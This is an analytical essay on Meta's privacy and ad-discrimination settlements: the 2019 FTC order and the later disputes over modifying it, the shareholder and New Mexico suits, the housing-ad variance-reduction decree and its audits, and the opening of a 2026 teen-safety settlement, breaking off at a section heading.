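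The order does not appear to prohibit automating privacy reviews. It requires "a privacy review" that assesses the risks, the safeguards and the notice to users, but it does not require a person to carry it out. There is also a reasonable case for automation, because a company that changes its products constantly will produce many trivial reviews, and people who must read them all may miss the few that matter.

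The danger is that the system classifies changes as low-risk based on answers from the product team, which usually wants to launch. A human reviewer can ask a question that isn't on the form, or notice that two harmless features become intrusive when combined. Meta may have found ways to handle such cases, but the assessor and the FTC are best placed to find out. If Meta replaces a safeguard partway through an assessment period, the assessor has to evaluate the new version separately and explain the basis for its opinion, but Meta does not have to publish the result.

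Much of what NPR described is also outside the 2020 order, which covers the privacy and security of personal information. Meta also reviews products for other risks, such as violent content and falsehoods, and the order would not stop it from automating or abandoning those reviews.

### How large $5 billion was

The penalty was about 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion and about 23 percent of that year's profit of $22.1 billion. A company of that size could pay it without selling anything or changing its plans. MIT Technology Review reported that Facebook's share price rose when news of the amount leaked.

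The penalty was, however, far larger than earlier privacy penalties. The FTC listed the largest of these as $275 million for the credit bureau Equifax, a proposed $230 million for British Airways and $148 million for Uber. Google had paid the FTC $22.5 million in 2012 for violating its own consent order, so Facebook paid about 220 times as much for the same type of offence.

Chopra objected to these comparisons because they ignored how much each company had gained. The FTC had estimated that Google made at most $4 million from its violation, so Google's penalty was more than five times its gains. At the same ratio, a $5 billion penalty would correspond to gains of about $890 million. Chopra believed that Facebook's gains were probably well above $5 billion, since access to friends' data had attracted developers and helped the company move into mobile advertising. In that case, Facebook would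 have profited from its violations even after paying the penalty.

This is a better test than a list of old fines. But Chopra did not estimate the gains either. He only gave reasons to think they were large. Many things drove Facebook's growth in those years, and it would have been very hard to prove in court how much of it came from misleading people about the data their friends' apps could access.

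The maximum penalty a court could have imposed depended on how it counted violations. In 2019 the maximum was $42,530 per violation. If a court had counted each day as a violation, a single failure lasting from December 2012 to June 2018, about 2,000 days, would have cost at most $85 million. If it had counted each deceived user, about 118,000 users would have been enough to reach $5 billion, and the government alleged that Facebook had deceived millions. The settlement was far above the first maximum and far below the theoretical maximum under the second method, so both sides had a reason to avoid a ruling on which method applied.

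### A settlement now or a trial later

Simons defended the deal as the best the agency could get with its limited authority. The alternative was years of litigation that would probably have achieved "far less", according to Next TV's *FTC's Simons*. *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* (2019) compared the new duties to speed bumps for a chief executive who liked to "move fast and break things". Wilson said the FTC had no legal power to remove Zuckerberg from the driver's seat but could stop him from deciding alone.

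Wilson also argued that a case about violating an order was the wrong place to decide what data companies may collect, because any relief had to relate to the violations in the complaint. Courts and Congress had previously criticised the FTC for exceeding its authority, and in the 1970s its detractors called it the second most powerful legislature in America. Wilson wanted Congress to pass a general privacy law and let the agency seek penalties for a first violation.

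The dissenters wanted the FTC to go to court. Slaughter would have sued both Facebook and Zuckerberg, and warned that the settlement neither forced accountability nor restricted what Facebook did with data. Chopra made a similar argument, noting that the new order does not forbid Facebook to collect any particular type of information and sets no limit on how much risk to users is acceptable. He compared the order to telling a carmaker to write down the pros and cons of seatbelts and then decide for itself whether to install them. He gave the example of Facebook's plan to connect its messaging services with Instagram and WhatsApp. Facebook would have to describe the plan's privacy risks, but could then go ahead without asking users.

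Chopra is right about the text, but the majority had a good reason to accept terms of this kind. The Supreme Court held in the Cleveland firefighters' case that a company can agree to duties that a judge could not impose after a trial. A court probably would not have redesigned Facebook's board over false statements about privacy settings, and an outright limit on data collection would have been even harder to win. Litigation was also riskier than it appeared at the time. Chopra wanted the FTC to recover Facebook's gains under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, but the Supreme Court closed that route in 2021, quite possibly before a trial against Facebook would have finished.

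The majority's position is much weaker on what the FTC gave up. The stipulated order released Facebook, its officers and its directors from every claim that they had broken the 2012 order before 12 June 2019, including violations the FTC had not discovered. It also released them from any other consumer-protection claim under the main section of the FTC Act that the FTC knew about by that date, without listing those claims. Chopra could not find another FTC order with such a broad release. Public Citizen, a consumer group, and three other organisations asked Judge Kelly to reject the settlement for this reason, but he did not.

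Some release of claims was inevitable, because companies pay to settle partly so they can stop worrying about old conduct. But a release that covers undiscovered violations rewards a company for keeping them secret. Chopra suggested two steps that would not have required a trial. The FTC could have demanded a sworn statement that Facebook knew of no other violations, or published a list of the claims it was dropping.

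The protection for individuals is also hard to justify. FTC orders bind a company's officers as well as the company, and the agency has obtained penalties from executives whom the original order did not name. Chopra noted that the majority cited no depositions of Zuckerberg or any other Facebook officer or director. The agency often charged the heads of small firms, and on the day it released its claims against Zuckerberg, it announced a case against the former chief executive of Cambridge Analytica. The evidence might have cleared Zuckerberg, but the FTC did not show that it had examined that evidence before releasing the claims.

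### The shareholders' case

Pension funds and other Facebook shareholders sued Zuckerberg and other current and former directors in Delaware. They accused the board of failing to stop repeated privacy violations and of overpaying the FTC to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Chopra had also suspected that the payment benefited Zuckerberg, though he considered $5 billion too little for what Facebook did.

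It was a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any money goes to the company. The investors relied partly on the Caremark doctrine, named after a 1996 Delaware ruling, under which directors can be liable for failing to oversee a company's compliance with the law. Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) notes that this was the first such case to reach trial. The trial began on 16 July 2025, and the parties settled the next day, before Zuckerberg had to testify.

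The settlement amount stayed secret until November, when a court filing disclosed that it was $190 million. Investors had once sought $8 billion, Hals reported for Reuters, though other accounts say at least $7 billion. The board also agreed to new policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblower protection. The Delaware court had approved the deal by April 2026, and insurers were to pay under it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026).

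The $190 million settlement is large for a suit of this kind but less than 4 percent of the FTC penalty. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the board had paid extra to protect Zuckerberg, and the examination under oath that Chopra had wanted in 2019 did not take place. The case did show that directors can be put on trial over how they supervised compliance with an FTC order.

### New Mexico's $25 billion

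The settlement released the federal government's claims, but the states were not parties to it. New Mexico's case over Facebook's privacy statements, which also grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, eventually led to an award far larger than the FTC's penalty.

In September 2026 a jury found that Meta had wilfully broken New Mexico's consumer law by misleading Facebook users about their data and about subjects such as misinformation and hate speech. On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew ordered the company to pay the state $25 billion. "Facebook promised users that they (the users) controlled their data. This was false," Mathew wrote (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*).

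The state's Unfair Practices Act allows a penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation. The court counted 43,899,720 unfair or deceptive practices and five unconscionable ones, according to EconoTimes' *New Mexico Judge Orders Meta to Pay $25 Billion Over Facebook Conduct* (2026). That is about twenty for every resident of New Mexico. The maximum was therefore:

43,899,725 × $5,000 = $219,498,625,000

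Mathew reduced this by almost 90 percent, to about $569 per violation. Hendricks (2026) reported in *'No corporation is too powerful'* that the unpaid amount grows by 15 percent a year, which is $3.75 billion in the first year, or about $10 million a day.

The award is five times what the FTC obtained for the whole country, which suggests that Simons was too pessimistic in predicting that litigation would bring in "far less." But New Mexico sued under a different statute, and a federal judge in 2020 might have counted violations by the day. The state also had to wait until 2026 for a judgment, while under the FTC's deal the Treasury received the penalty and the new duties took effect in 2020. New Mexico may still not collect the full sum. Meta said it was confident of winning on appeal and that the state was trying to tax speech. Investors seemed unworried, as Meta's shares were trading 2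 percent higher after the announcement.

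## The FTC's attempt to tighten the 2020 order

The 2020 order had been in force for three years when the FTC tried to tighten it. On 3 May 2023 the agency issued an order to show cause, which gave Meta thirty days to explain why it should not face stricter terms. The commissioners voted 3–0, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's note *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from "Monetizing" Minors' Data*. Meta had consented to the 2012 and 2020 orders but refused the new terms, and by early December 2026 no part of the proposal had taken effect.

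The FTC called this an "unusual step". It explained in its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Proposed Changes to the 2020 Privacy Order* that this was the third time it had had to deal with Meta's privacy and security problems. JD Supra (2023) reported that Andy Stone, Meta's head of communications, called the announcement a "political stunt".

### The proposed terms

The biggest proposed change concerned users under 18. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* would have let Meta use their information only for security and to provide a service, such as a teenager's Instagram feed. Meta could not have used the data for advertising or to improve its models and algorithms, even after the user turned 18. Yuan and Swift (2026), in *US FTC fights Meta's fresh attempt to stop reopening*, note that this could stop Meta from training AI on minors' data. The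 clause would have limited how Meta makes money, which goes beyond the 2020 order's main focus on how the company makes decisions about data.

The FTC also wanted to bar Meta from releasing any new or modified product, service or feature until the company's assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme fully complied with the order and had no material gaps or weaknesses. Because Meta changes its apps constantly, a few months under this ban could easily be worse for it than a fine.

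The proposal would also give the assessor a strong incentive to call a gap immaterial, because an honest list of gaps would freeze the product plans of the client that pays the assessor. Meta (2024) made a related objection in its formal response, arguing that the FTC was misusing the assessment in a way that would harm the agency's own later efforts.

The remaining changes were narrower. The FTC proposed to extend the existing protections for facial-recognition templates, the digital maps of faces that software uses to identify people, to Meta's future uses. Meta would also have had to get consent for more kinds of changes to its data practices, protect information held by companies it acquired, and report its own breaches of its commitments, not just misuse of data by outsiders.

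Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya voted to start the process but questioned whether the FTC could impose the clause on minors' data. According to MLex's *US FTC's Bedoya registers 'concerns' about agency's ability* (2023), he wrote that the agency had to identify a "nexus" between the original order, the later violations and the new terms, and he was not convinced that one existed. His doubt seems well founded, because the FTC's main allegation about children concerned whom they could talk to, not what Meta earned from their data.

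### Gaps and coding errors

Some of the FTC's evidence came from Protiviti, a consulting firm that Meta had chosen as its assessor with the government's approval. Protiviti's first report covered 25 October 2020 to 22 April 2021, the first six months of the new privacy programme. The FTC blacked out most of the findings, including the number of gaps, in the public version of its order to show cause, though its supporting document devotes more than a thousand numbered paragraphs to the findings.

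Some of the report became public when Judge Randolph Moss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia quoted it in his opinion in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*. Protiviti credited Facebook with "extensive investments" and found the key foundations in place, but wrote that "substantial additional work is required". The FTC concluded from the number and seriousness of the gaps that Meta had failed to establish an effective programme. Meta replied that a programme can have gaps and still be effective.

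Facebook had little time to rebuild privacy controls for billions of users and had warned the FTC to expect gaps, but it had also agreed to have the programme running within 180 days. Some of the problems involved outside developers, who were central to both earlier cases. The public cannot judge how serious the gaps were without the blacked-out text.

The report was more critical than PwC's favourable 2017 opinion, so the stricter rules on evidence in the 2020 order may have worked. But the FTC received the report in July 2021 and took 22 months to propose anything in response.

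The agency's other allegations concerned software errors. Meta had promised parents that children on Messenger Kids, its messaging app for under-13s, could talk only to contacts the parents had approved. From June 2018 to July 2019, when a child on an Android device started a group chat with several friends, the app did not check whether those friends had permission to talk to one another, so two children whose parents had never approved the contact could end up in the same chat. Other errors let people on the ordinary Messenger app add people the parents had not approved to a child's video call. Meta fixed one of these in January 2019, but another appeared in May and lasted until July.

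Facebook had also announced in April 2018 that apps would lose access to a user's data if the user had not opened them for 90 days, but some apps continued to receive the data until June 2020.

Meta said it had quickly found and fixed the errors and reported them to the FTC and to users, according to ZwillGen, a law firm. In its formal response, Meta denied breaking any order or law. It also argued that the FTC already knew about the Messenger Kids errors when the 2020 order took effect, so they could not count as a change in conditions since then. If Meta has the dates right, that argument is hard to rebut, and the FTC would have to rely on other evidence or on the public interest.

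The 2019 settlement also limited what the government could have won in a penalty suit. It released claims up to 12 June 2019, which left only about three weeks of the Messenger Kids errors to sue over. This may help explain why the FTC tried to change the order instead, although the agency did not give this reason.

### The FTC's reading of Section 5(b)

The FTC relies on Section 5(b) of the FTC Act for its claim that it can change a negotiated order without the company's consent. That section allows the agency to modify any order "made or issued by it under this section". The FTC must first give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and must find that changed conditions of fact or law, or the public interest, require the modification.

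Meta argued that Section 5(b) covers only orders that follow a hearing, which a company that settles never has. In its January 2025 decision, the FTC answered that settling companies merely waive the hearing, and that the order still rests on Section 5. It pointed out that another part of the section refers to a final order "other than a consent order". Congress would hardly have needed that exception if Section 5 did not cover consent orders. The FTC added that it has only the powers Congress gives it, so on Meta's reading it could not issue consent orders at all.

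Meta had a better argument, based on a clause missing from the 2019 settlement papers. The FTC's rules require a company that settles a complaint to acknowledge that the agency can modify the resulting order just as it could modify one issued after a trial. Facebook signed such a clause in 2011, but the 2019 papers did not repeat it. Meta contended that the omission was deliberate, and that no company would pay $5 billion for a settlement the FTC could rewrite.

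The FTC responded that the clause missing from Facebook's 2019 papers only gives notice of a power the statute already confers, and that the 2011 agreement was still in force. It also argued that Meta still had the release of claims it had paid for. The agency cited contested modifications from the 1960s and 1970s, but those are imperfect precedents because the companies involved had signed the clause.

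The FTC has the stronger case on the wording of the statute. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican who became the agency's chairman later that month, agreed with the Democratic majority that the agency could modify consent orders. In *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) also rejected Meta's claim that the FTC was unlawfully enforcing its own order. Enforcement means compelling a company to obey, which only a court can do, and changing an order's terms does not compel anyone to obey them. He blamed the confusion on the agency's own loose use of the word.

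Meta also warned that companies would be less willing to settle if the FTC could reopen the terms later. That is probably true to some extent, since a settlement is worth less to a company if its terms might change. But nobody could have written privacy rules in 2020 that would still fit in 2040, and the same statute lets companies ask for looser terms.

The January 2025 decision did not settle whether the evidence justified the proposed changes. It also left the courts to decide whether the 2020 order belonged to the FTC at all, which could make the other questions irrelevant.

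### Meta goes to court

On 31 May 2023, according to Tech Policy Press, Meta asked the court that had approved the 2019 settlement to block the FTC's proceeding. It argued that the FTC order attached to the court's own order was part of the court's judgment, so only a judge could change it, under the rules for reopening final judgments.

The choice of forum affects who finds the facts. If the FTC modifies the order, Meta can appeal, but the appeals court must accept the agency's factual findings if the evidence supports them. If the power to modify it belongs to Judge Kelly, the government must first persuade him of the facts.

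Kelly ruled against Meta on 27 November 2023 in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (*United States of America v. Facebook, Inc*, 2023). He explained that he had ordered Facebook to consent to the new FTC order but had not ordered it to comply with that order's terms. The FTC had adopted the terms itself a few days later, and two commissioners had felt free to dissent. He therefore had no jurisdiction over changes to them. He also declined to treat the missing clause as a waiver, because a party gives up a statutory right only by an express statement.

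Two days later Meta appealed and filed a second lawsuit on constitutional grounds. In January 2024 the court also refused to stop the FTC during the appeal, finding that the "mammoth company" had not shown it would suffer harm, according to Law360's *United States of America v. Facebook, Inc*.

### The constitutional challenge

In the second lawsuit, Meta argued that the FTC's proceeding denied it the jury trial that the Seventh Amendment guarantees in the kinds of suits common-law courts traditionally heard. It also argued that the FTC was acting as both prosecutor and judge. The agency keeps the staff who argue the case out of the commissioners' deliberations, and Meta could appeal the result. But the commissioners had found "good cause" to adopt the new terms before Meta responded, and the same body would make the final decision.

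In March 2024, Moss refused to block the proceeding. Meta had not shown that taking part would cause it irreparable harm, and he thought Supreme Court precedent ruled out each of its constitutional arguments. "This is not a difficult case," he wrote of the law as it stood. On 29 March the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, also refused to block it. The court found that none of Meta's five constitutional claims was likely to succeed.

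These rulings were preliminary. Moss did not dismiss the lawsuit, because the Supreme Court was about to decide a related case, *SEC v. Jarkesy*. In June 2024 the Court held that when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties for fraud, the defendant has a right to a jury trial.

*Jarkesy* probably helps Meta less than it might seem to, because the right to a jury has traditionally applied to claims for money, and the FTC cannot impose penalties when it modifies an order. It can only set duties for the future. Meta can still argue that the agency would be deciding whether it broke the law. The courts have not resolved this, because Moss put the lawsuit on hold in July 2025 at Meta's request. *Judge Stays FTC, Meta Dispute Over Privacy Consent Order Changes* (Mealey's, 2025) reported that he expected the case before Kelly to decide the dispute.

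### The appeals court's reversal

By then the D.C. Circuit had revived the case before Judge Kelly. It held on 16 May 2025 that the attached FTC order was part of the district court's order after all (FindLaw, *United States of America v. Facebook, Inc*).

The judges found the wording of the two documents inconclusive, so they relied on what Kelly had written when he approved the settlement in 2020. He had said the court's order would "impose injunctive relief", and had noted how precisely it set out Facebook's obligations. The five-page order itself contained almost none of those obligations, so he must have been describing the attachment. He had also warned Facebook of harsher consequences if it violated the attached terms, which would have made little sense if he had no power over them.

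The D.C. Circuit decided only that Kelly had jurisdiction over both documents. It sent back to him the question of whether the FTC could also change the attached order, so the dispute remained largely unresolved after nearly two years of litigation.

Meta then renewed its request for an injunction. It argued that the FTC "may not modify a final judgment" of a federal court and that doing so would deprive Meta of "the forum for which it bargained", according to MediaPost's *Meta Renews Battle With FTC Over Teen Data*. The government, which had maintained the FTC's position after the change of administration, opposed the request in April 2026. MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026) quotes the government's reply that Meta had negotiated "against a statutory backdrop" that allowed the FTC to modify its own order.

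Meta's lawyer told the court on 12 November 2026 that it had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. No ruling was public by early December.

Meta's position is much stronger than it was in 2023, because an agency normally cannot rewrite a court's judgment. But the FTC issued the same terms as its own order, and Section 5(b) covers any order the agency issues under the statute. The 2020 order also lets Meta ask the FTC to modify certain parts under Section 5(b), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a judge can change it.

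Meta's success on appeal may also work against it. If the 2020 order is part of a court judgment, Meta could face contempt as well as civil penalties for breaking it. Its lawyer, James Rouhandeh, appeared to accept this at a hearing before the commissioners in November 2024. When Ferguson asked what the government could do about a violation, Rouhandeh agreed that it could seek contempt or civil penalties in court (FTC transcript, 2024).

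### Drafting around the dispute

By early December 2026 the proposal had been pending for more than 1,300 days. The 120-day deadline for ruling on a company's request to change an order does not apply when the FTC itself wants to tighten one. Users who were 15 when the FTC proposed to stop Meta profiting from their data are now adults. Protiviti's findings are more than five years old, so the agency would probably need new evidence about how the privacy programme works today.

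Two sentences in the 2019 settlement papers could have prevented most of the litigation by stating whether the attached FTC order was part of the court's judgment and who could change it. For example, the papers could have allowed the FTC to modify the order under Section 5(b) without the court's permission. Facebook might have refused or asked for a lower penalty in return, but both sides would have known what they were agreeing to. The FTC could also amend its rule to require the standard clause whenever a company consents to a modified order, not just when it settles a new complaint.

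A drafter can also avoid some modifications by including stricter terms in the original order that take effect if a specified event occurs. For example, the 2020 order could have required Meta to stop giving new developers access to data if two assessments in a row found the same material gap in its oversight of outside developers, until it fixed the problem. The government could then have asked a court to enforce an existing duty. Meta could still have disputed whether the gap was material, but not whether the FTC had the power to impose the pause. A pause limited to one activity would also put less pressure on the assessor than a halt to every launch.

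Triggers work only for problems the drafters foresee. Few people negotiating with Facebook in 2019 would have thought to restrict the use of teenagers' posts to train AI, so a twenty-year order also needs a clear procedure for adding terms later.

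## The housing-advertising settlement and its numerical targets

The FTC's privacy orders mostly governed how Meta made decisions and left the results to the company. But in June 2022 Meta accepted a consent decree that led to numerical limits on how far its software could skew the audience for housing ads. The decree settled *United States v. Meta Platforms*, a case in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. The case was the government's first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*.

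### How ad delivery could discriminate

The Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination in housing, including housing ads, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2022) challenged three parts of Facebook's ad system. The first was targeting options that, until at least 2019, let advertisers include or exclude people by protected traits or close proxies. The second was a tool called Lookalike Audience, later Special Ad Audience, which used sex, among other things, to find users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. The third was ad delivery, which begins after the advertiser has chosen whom to target.

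An ad usually reaches only some of the people it targets. Facebook's software helps select them by predicting who is most likely to click, using data that contains or reflects protected traits. If a landlord targets every adult in a city and the software predicts that women click on rental listings more often than men, the ad goes mostly to women, even though the landlord never asked for that. The government alleged that Facebook's delivery system steered housing ads away from some users in this way because of traits such as sex and race. Meta denied liability.

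Facebook had already removed many targeting options for housing ads in 2019 to settle a lawsuit by civil rights groups. It could not fix skewed ad delivery the same way, because the skew came from predictions and there was no targeting option to remove.

### Signing first and agreeing the numbers later

Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta had to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads and give the government 30 days to object to any new targeting option. It also had to build a "Variance Reduction System" to correct ad delivery. The two sides signed before agreeing how well this system had to work, and gave themselves until December 2022 to set targets, with monthly updates on Meta's tests. If they failed to agree, the settlement would become void and the government could resume litigation.

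This was a sensible way to handle a technology that did not exist yet. The government saw test results before committing to any targets, and Meta had a strong reason to offer acceptable ones. The parties reached a final agreement in January 2023, after a short extension, and the decree ran until 27 June 2026.

The agreement also stated how its terms could change, which the FTC's 2019 settlement papers with Facebook had left unclear. The parties could jointly ask the court to modify it. If only one of them wanted to end the decree early, it had to negotiate for at least another 60 days before applying to the judge.

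### How the system measures a skewed audience

The system compares two audiences. The first, the eligible audience, is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Each person counts in proportion to the number of ads they saw in that time. If a city has equal numbers of eligible men and women, but the women see twice as many ads, women count for two-thirds of the eligible audience. The weighting reflects that people who scroll more give Meta more chances to show them ads.

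The actual audience is the people who saw the ad. The system counts this audience in impressions, or single showings, so someone who sees the ad five times counts five times.

The "variance" is the smallest share of the ad's impressions that would have to move between groups to make the two audiences match. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's percentages in the two audiences.

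Take an ad with 2,000 impressions, an eligible audience that is 50% women and an actual audience that is 62% women. Women saw it 1,240 times and men 760 times:

½ × (|50% − 62%| + |50% − 38%|) = ½ × (12% + 12%) = 12%

The halving avoids double counting, because each impression that moves from women to men narrows both gaps. This ad exceeds both of the variance limits the parties chose, 10% and 5%. It would meet the 10% limit if women received 60% of its impressions, and the 5% limit if they received 55%.

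Meta cannot take back an impression, so it has to correct the split with later ones. If the next 400 impressions split evenly, women would have 1,440 out of 2,400, exactly 60%. If 40% of the new impressions went to women, 200 new impressions would be enough to reach 60%.

### Estimating race and adjusting bids

Users state their sex in their profiles, but Meta does not collect their race. It estimates race using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname and ZIP code with census statistics to calculate the probability that the person is Black, Hispanic, white or of another group. If the probability for one group exceeds 50%, Meta counts the person as a member of that group. Otherwise it counts them as unknown and leaves their impressions out of the calculation for race.

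*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta's engineers built the rest of the system. It processes users in batches and keeps only the totals, with random noise added, which makes it hard to work out any individual's race.

Meta makes the correction in the auction it runs whenever it has space for an ad. Ads compete on a score that combines the advertiser's bid with the ad's quality, and the system can raise or lower a housing ad's bid for a particular user. Two models, one for sex and one for race, each receive a numerical summary of that user's activity and a record of which groups the ad has reached too little so far. Each predicts whether showing the ad to that user would narrow the gap, and the bid rises only if both predict that it would.

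The summary excludes sex and race, but the models could hardly work unless people's activity gave some indication of both. Meta was therefore correcting the skew in delivery with much the same kind of information that had caused it. In a two-week test, the system cut the share of housing ads above the 10% limit by 76% for sex and 54% for race.

### The targets and what the reviewer found

The decree required a set percentage of housing ads, not all of them, to stay within the limits. Guidehouse, an outside consulting firm, checked the figures every four months. Meta proposed and paid the firm, with the government's consent. The table shows the targets from the letter that the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) filed for both sides, next to the results in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). The December 2023 targets applied for the rest of the term.

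| Housing ads | Trait | Variance limit | By 30 April 2023 | By 31 August 2023 | By 31 December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex | 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Sex | 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Estimated race | 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | Estimated race | 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |
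| At least 300 impressions | Sex | 10% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| At least 300 impressions | Sex | 5% | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| At least 300 impressions | Estimated race | 10% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| At least 300 impressions | Estimated race | 5% | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

The ad in the example would not have violated the decree on its own, because even the final targets allowed 8.3% of the larger ads to exceed the 10% limit for sex and 19% to exceed it for race.

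Guidehouse first created an artificial population from census surnames and ZIP codes, ran it through its own version of the calculation and compared the output with Meta's. It then used totals that Meta supplied to recalculate the variance of every housing ad in the period. Its first review, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), found that Meta had met all eight targets, with a narrowest margin of 2.4 percentage points. Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's to the decimal in both that review and the 2024 report.

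This duty was much easier to verify than Facebook's earlier duty to run a reasonable privacy programme. PwC had to form an opinion about controls Facebook had designed, whereas Guidehouse had a formula and a list of targets, so another firm with the same data should have reached the same answer. If Meta had missed a target, the two sides could have disputed the data, but not what a reasonable company would have done.

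However, the exact match is weaker evidence than it looks because Guidehouse started from Meta's own totals. If Meta had miscounted the impressions, both calculations would have been wrong in the same way. Testing Meta's method on an artificial population could not reveal errors in its real records.

Guidehouse also found that the results for race depended heavily on the 50% cut-off. In its own calculation on the artificial data, 96.0% of ads met the 10% limit with that cut-off, but only 59.5% of the same ads, shown to the same people, did when it raised the cut-off to 60%. Meta probably did not choose 50% to pass the test, since Guidehouse accepted the figure as standard practice and Meta had described it in a white paper seven months before the settlement. The random noise mostly made Meta's ads look more skewed than they were.

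The agreement let Meta mark information as confidential, and Guidehouse could share that information only with the government. The totals for individual ads stayed private. But the Department of Justice published Guidehouse's reports, including the results for every target and the reviewer's reservations. Anyone could see how close Meta had come to failing, which was impossible with PwC's redacted assessment.

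If Meta missed a target, it would at first have had only to explain the failure and say how it would fix it. After two failures in a row, either side could begin a dispute procedure, and the government had to allow at least 60 days for talks before going to court. The judge could then impose any remedy the law allowed, but the agreement set no automatic fine for a missed target.

### How Meta could meet the targets while harm remained

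Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed. Meta earned that much from advertising about every 32 seconds in 2021, based on the revenue figure in the complaint. The prospect of a trial over its main source of income may well have influenced Meta, but the penalty can hardly have done so.

A more serious problem is that the targets did not cover traits such as disability and national origin, or combinations of traits, as Ebadolahi (2025) points out in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the advocacy group Upturn. An ad could reach enough women and enough Black users while reaching very few Black women.

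Counting impressions rather than people created another gap. In an extreme example from *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the study behind Ebadolahi's explainer, 100 men each see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times. If the eligible audience is evenly split between men and women, the variance is zero. Meta already counts how many different people see an ad, so the parties could have set targets for that as well.

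The targets also gave a small campaign the same weight as a large one. Imana and colleagues used a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads on Meta's platforms, for which figures are public, to examine what would happen if Meta let the largest 19% exceed the 10% limit for race. Those ads accounted for 78.9% of the sample's impressions. The study does not show that Meta treated large housing campaigns this way, but the decree would have allowed it. Separate targets for the largest campaigns would have closed this gap without making the reviewer's job much harder.

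Imana and colleagues also tested the system from outside. They ran 36 pairs of ads, each with a $20 budget, and switched the system on for one ad in each pair by labelling it as housing. They used ads for products such as hair care and golf, because Meta can reject housing ads that lack the label. In the race tests, all 18 ads run without the system had a variance above 10%, while all 18 run with it were below 10%, including 15 below 5%.

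The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads with the system switched on. This makes the system look somewhat better, since those ads tend to be close to their own average. But ads that normally attract very different audiences ended up with similar ones, so the system clearly had an effect.

With the system on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12% more. In four of six tests with the hair-care ad, both of the groups compared saw less of it. The targets did not prevent this outcome, called levelling down, in which the gap shrinks because the better-served group loses and the other group gains nothing.

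Some of the loss of reach may be avoidable. The researchers also divided each budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women and ran a separate ad for each group. This generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. But to use this method, Meta would have to sort individual users by race, which its system is designed to avoid.

Timmaraju and colleagues defend the baseline on the ground that Meta's delivery software does not influence it. Advertisers also keep the audience they chose, within Meta's restrictions on targeting. The decree therefore addressed the skew that Meta's software added, which was what the government had alleged about delivery. It did not guarantee that more people would see housing ads. That is a fair defence of the decree's scope, but it does not justify counting only impressions or ignoring campaign size.

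### Job and credit ads, where the targets did not apply

The decree covered only housing, but Meta chose to extend the system to job and credit ads, as its *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) explains. Imana and colleagues could therefore compare a binding target with a voluntary commitment inside the same company. They ran the hair-care ad under each label. The audience was 43–44% Black when the ad was labeled as housing, close to their estimate of the baseline, and 55–60% Black when it was labeled as a job or credit ad, not far from the 60–65% they found with the system off.

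The test used one ad and three audiences, and Meta may have had technical reasons for the difference. Still, the system worked much better for housing ads, where Meta had to meet numerical targets and an outsider checked the results. Meta had not published any targets for job and credit ads, so advertisers and users could not tell that the system was correcting those ads less.

### After June 2026

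The injunction bound Meta only during the decree's term, which ended on 27 June 2026. Neither side appears to have announced an extension. Without one, the decree no longer requires Meta to run the system or pay a reviewer, and it is unclear whether Meta still corrects housing ads to the same standard. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the latest of which covers ads only up to August 2024.

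The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta's ads, and the government's promise not to sue again over the same allegations ended with the decree. But in a new case the government would have to prove discrimination, whereas under the decree it only had to show that Meta had missed a target. It would also no longer have the regular figures that the decree required Meta to provide.

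## The 2026 settlement between Meta and the states over teenagers' safety

Two months after the housing decree ended, Meta accepted a much broader one. On 26 August 2026 it settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories. They had accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to keep children and teenagers hooked and of misleading the public about the risks. Meta denied the allegations but agreed to pay up to about $17 billion over ten years, limit the time teenagers spend on the two apps, and check the age of every user in those jurisdictions. On the day the deal became public, a federal judge in Oakland, California, entered it as a consent judgment, another name for a consent decree.

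### The lawsuit and its one-day approval

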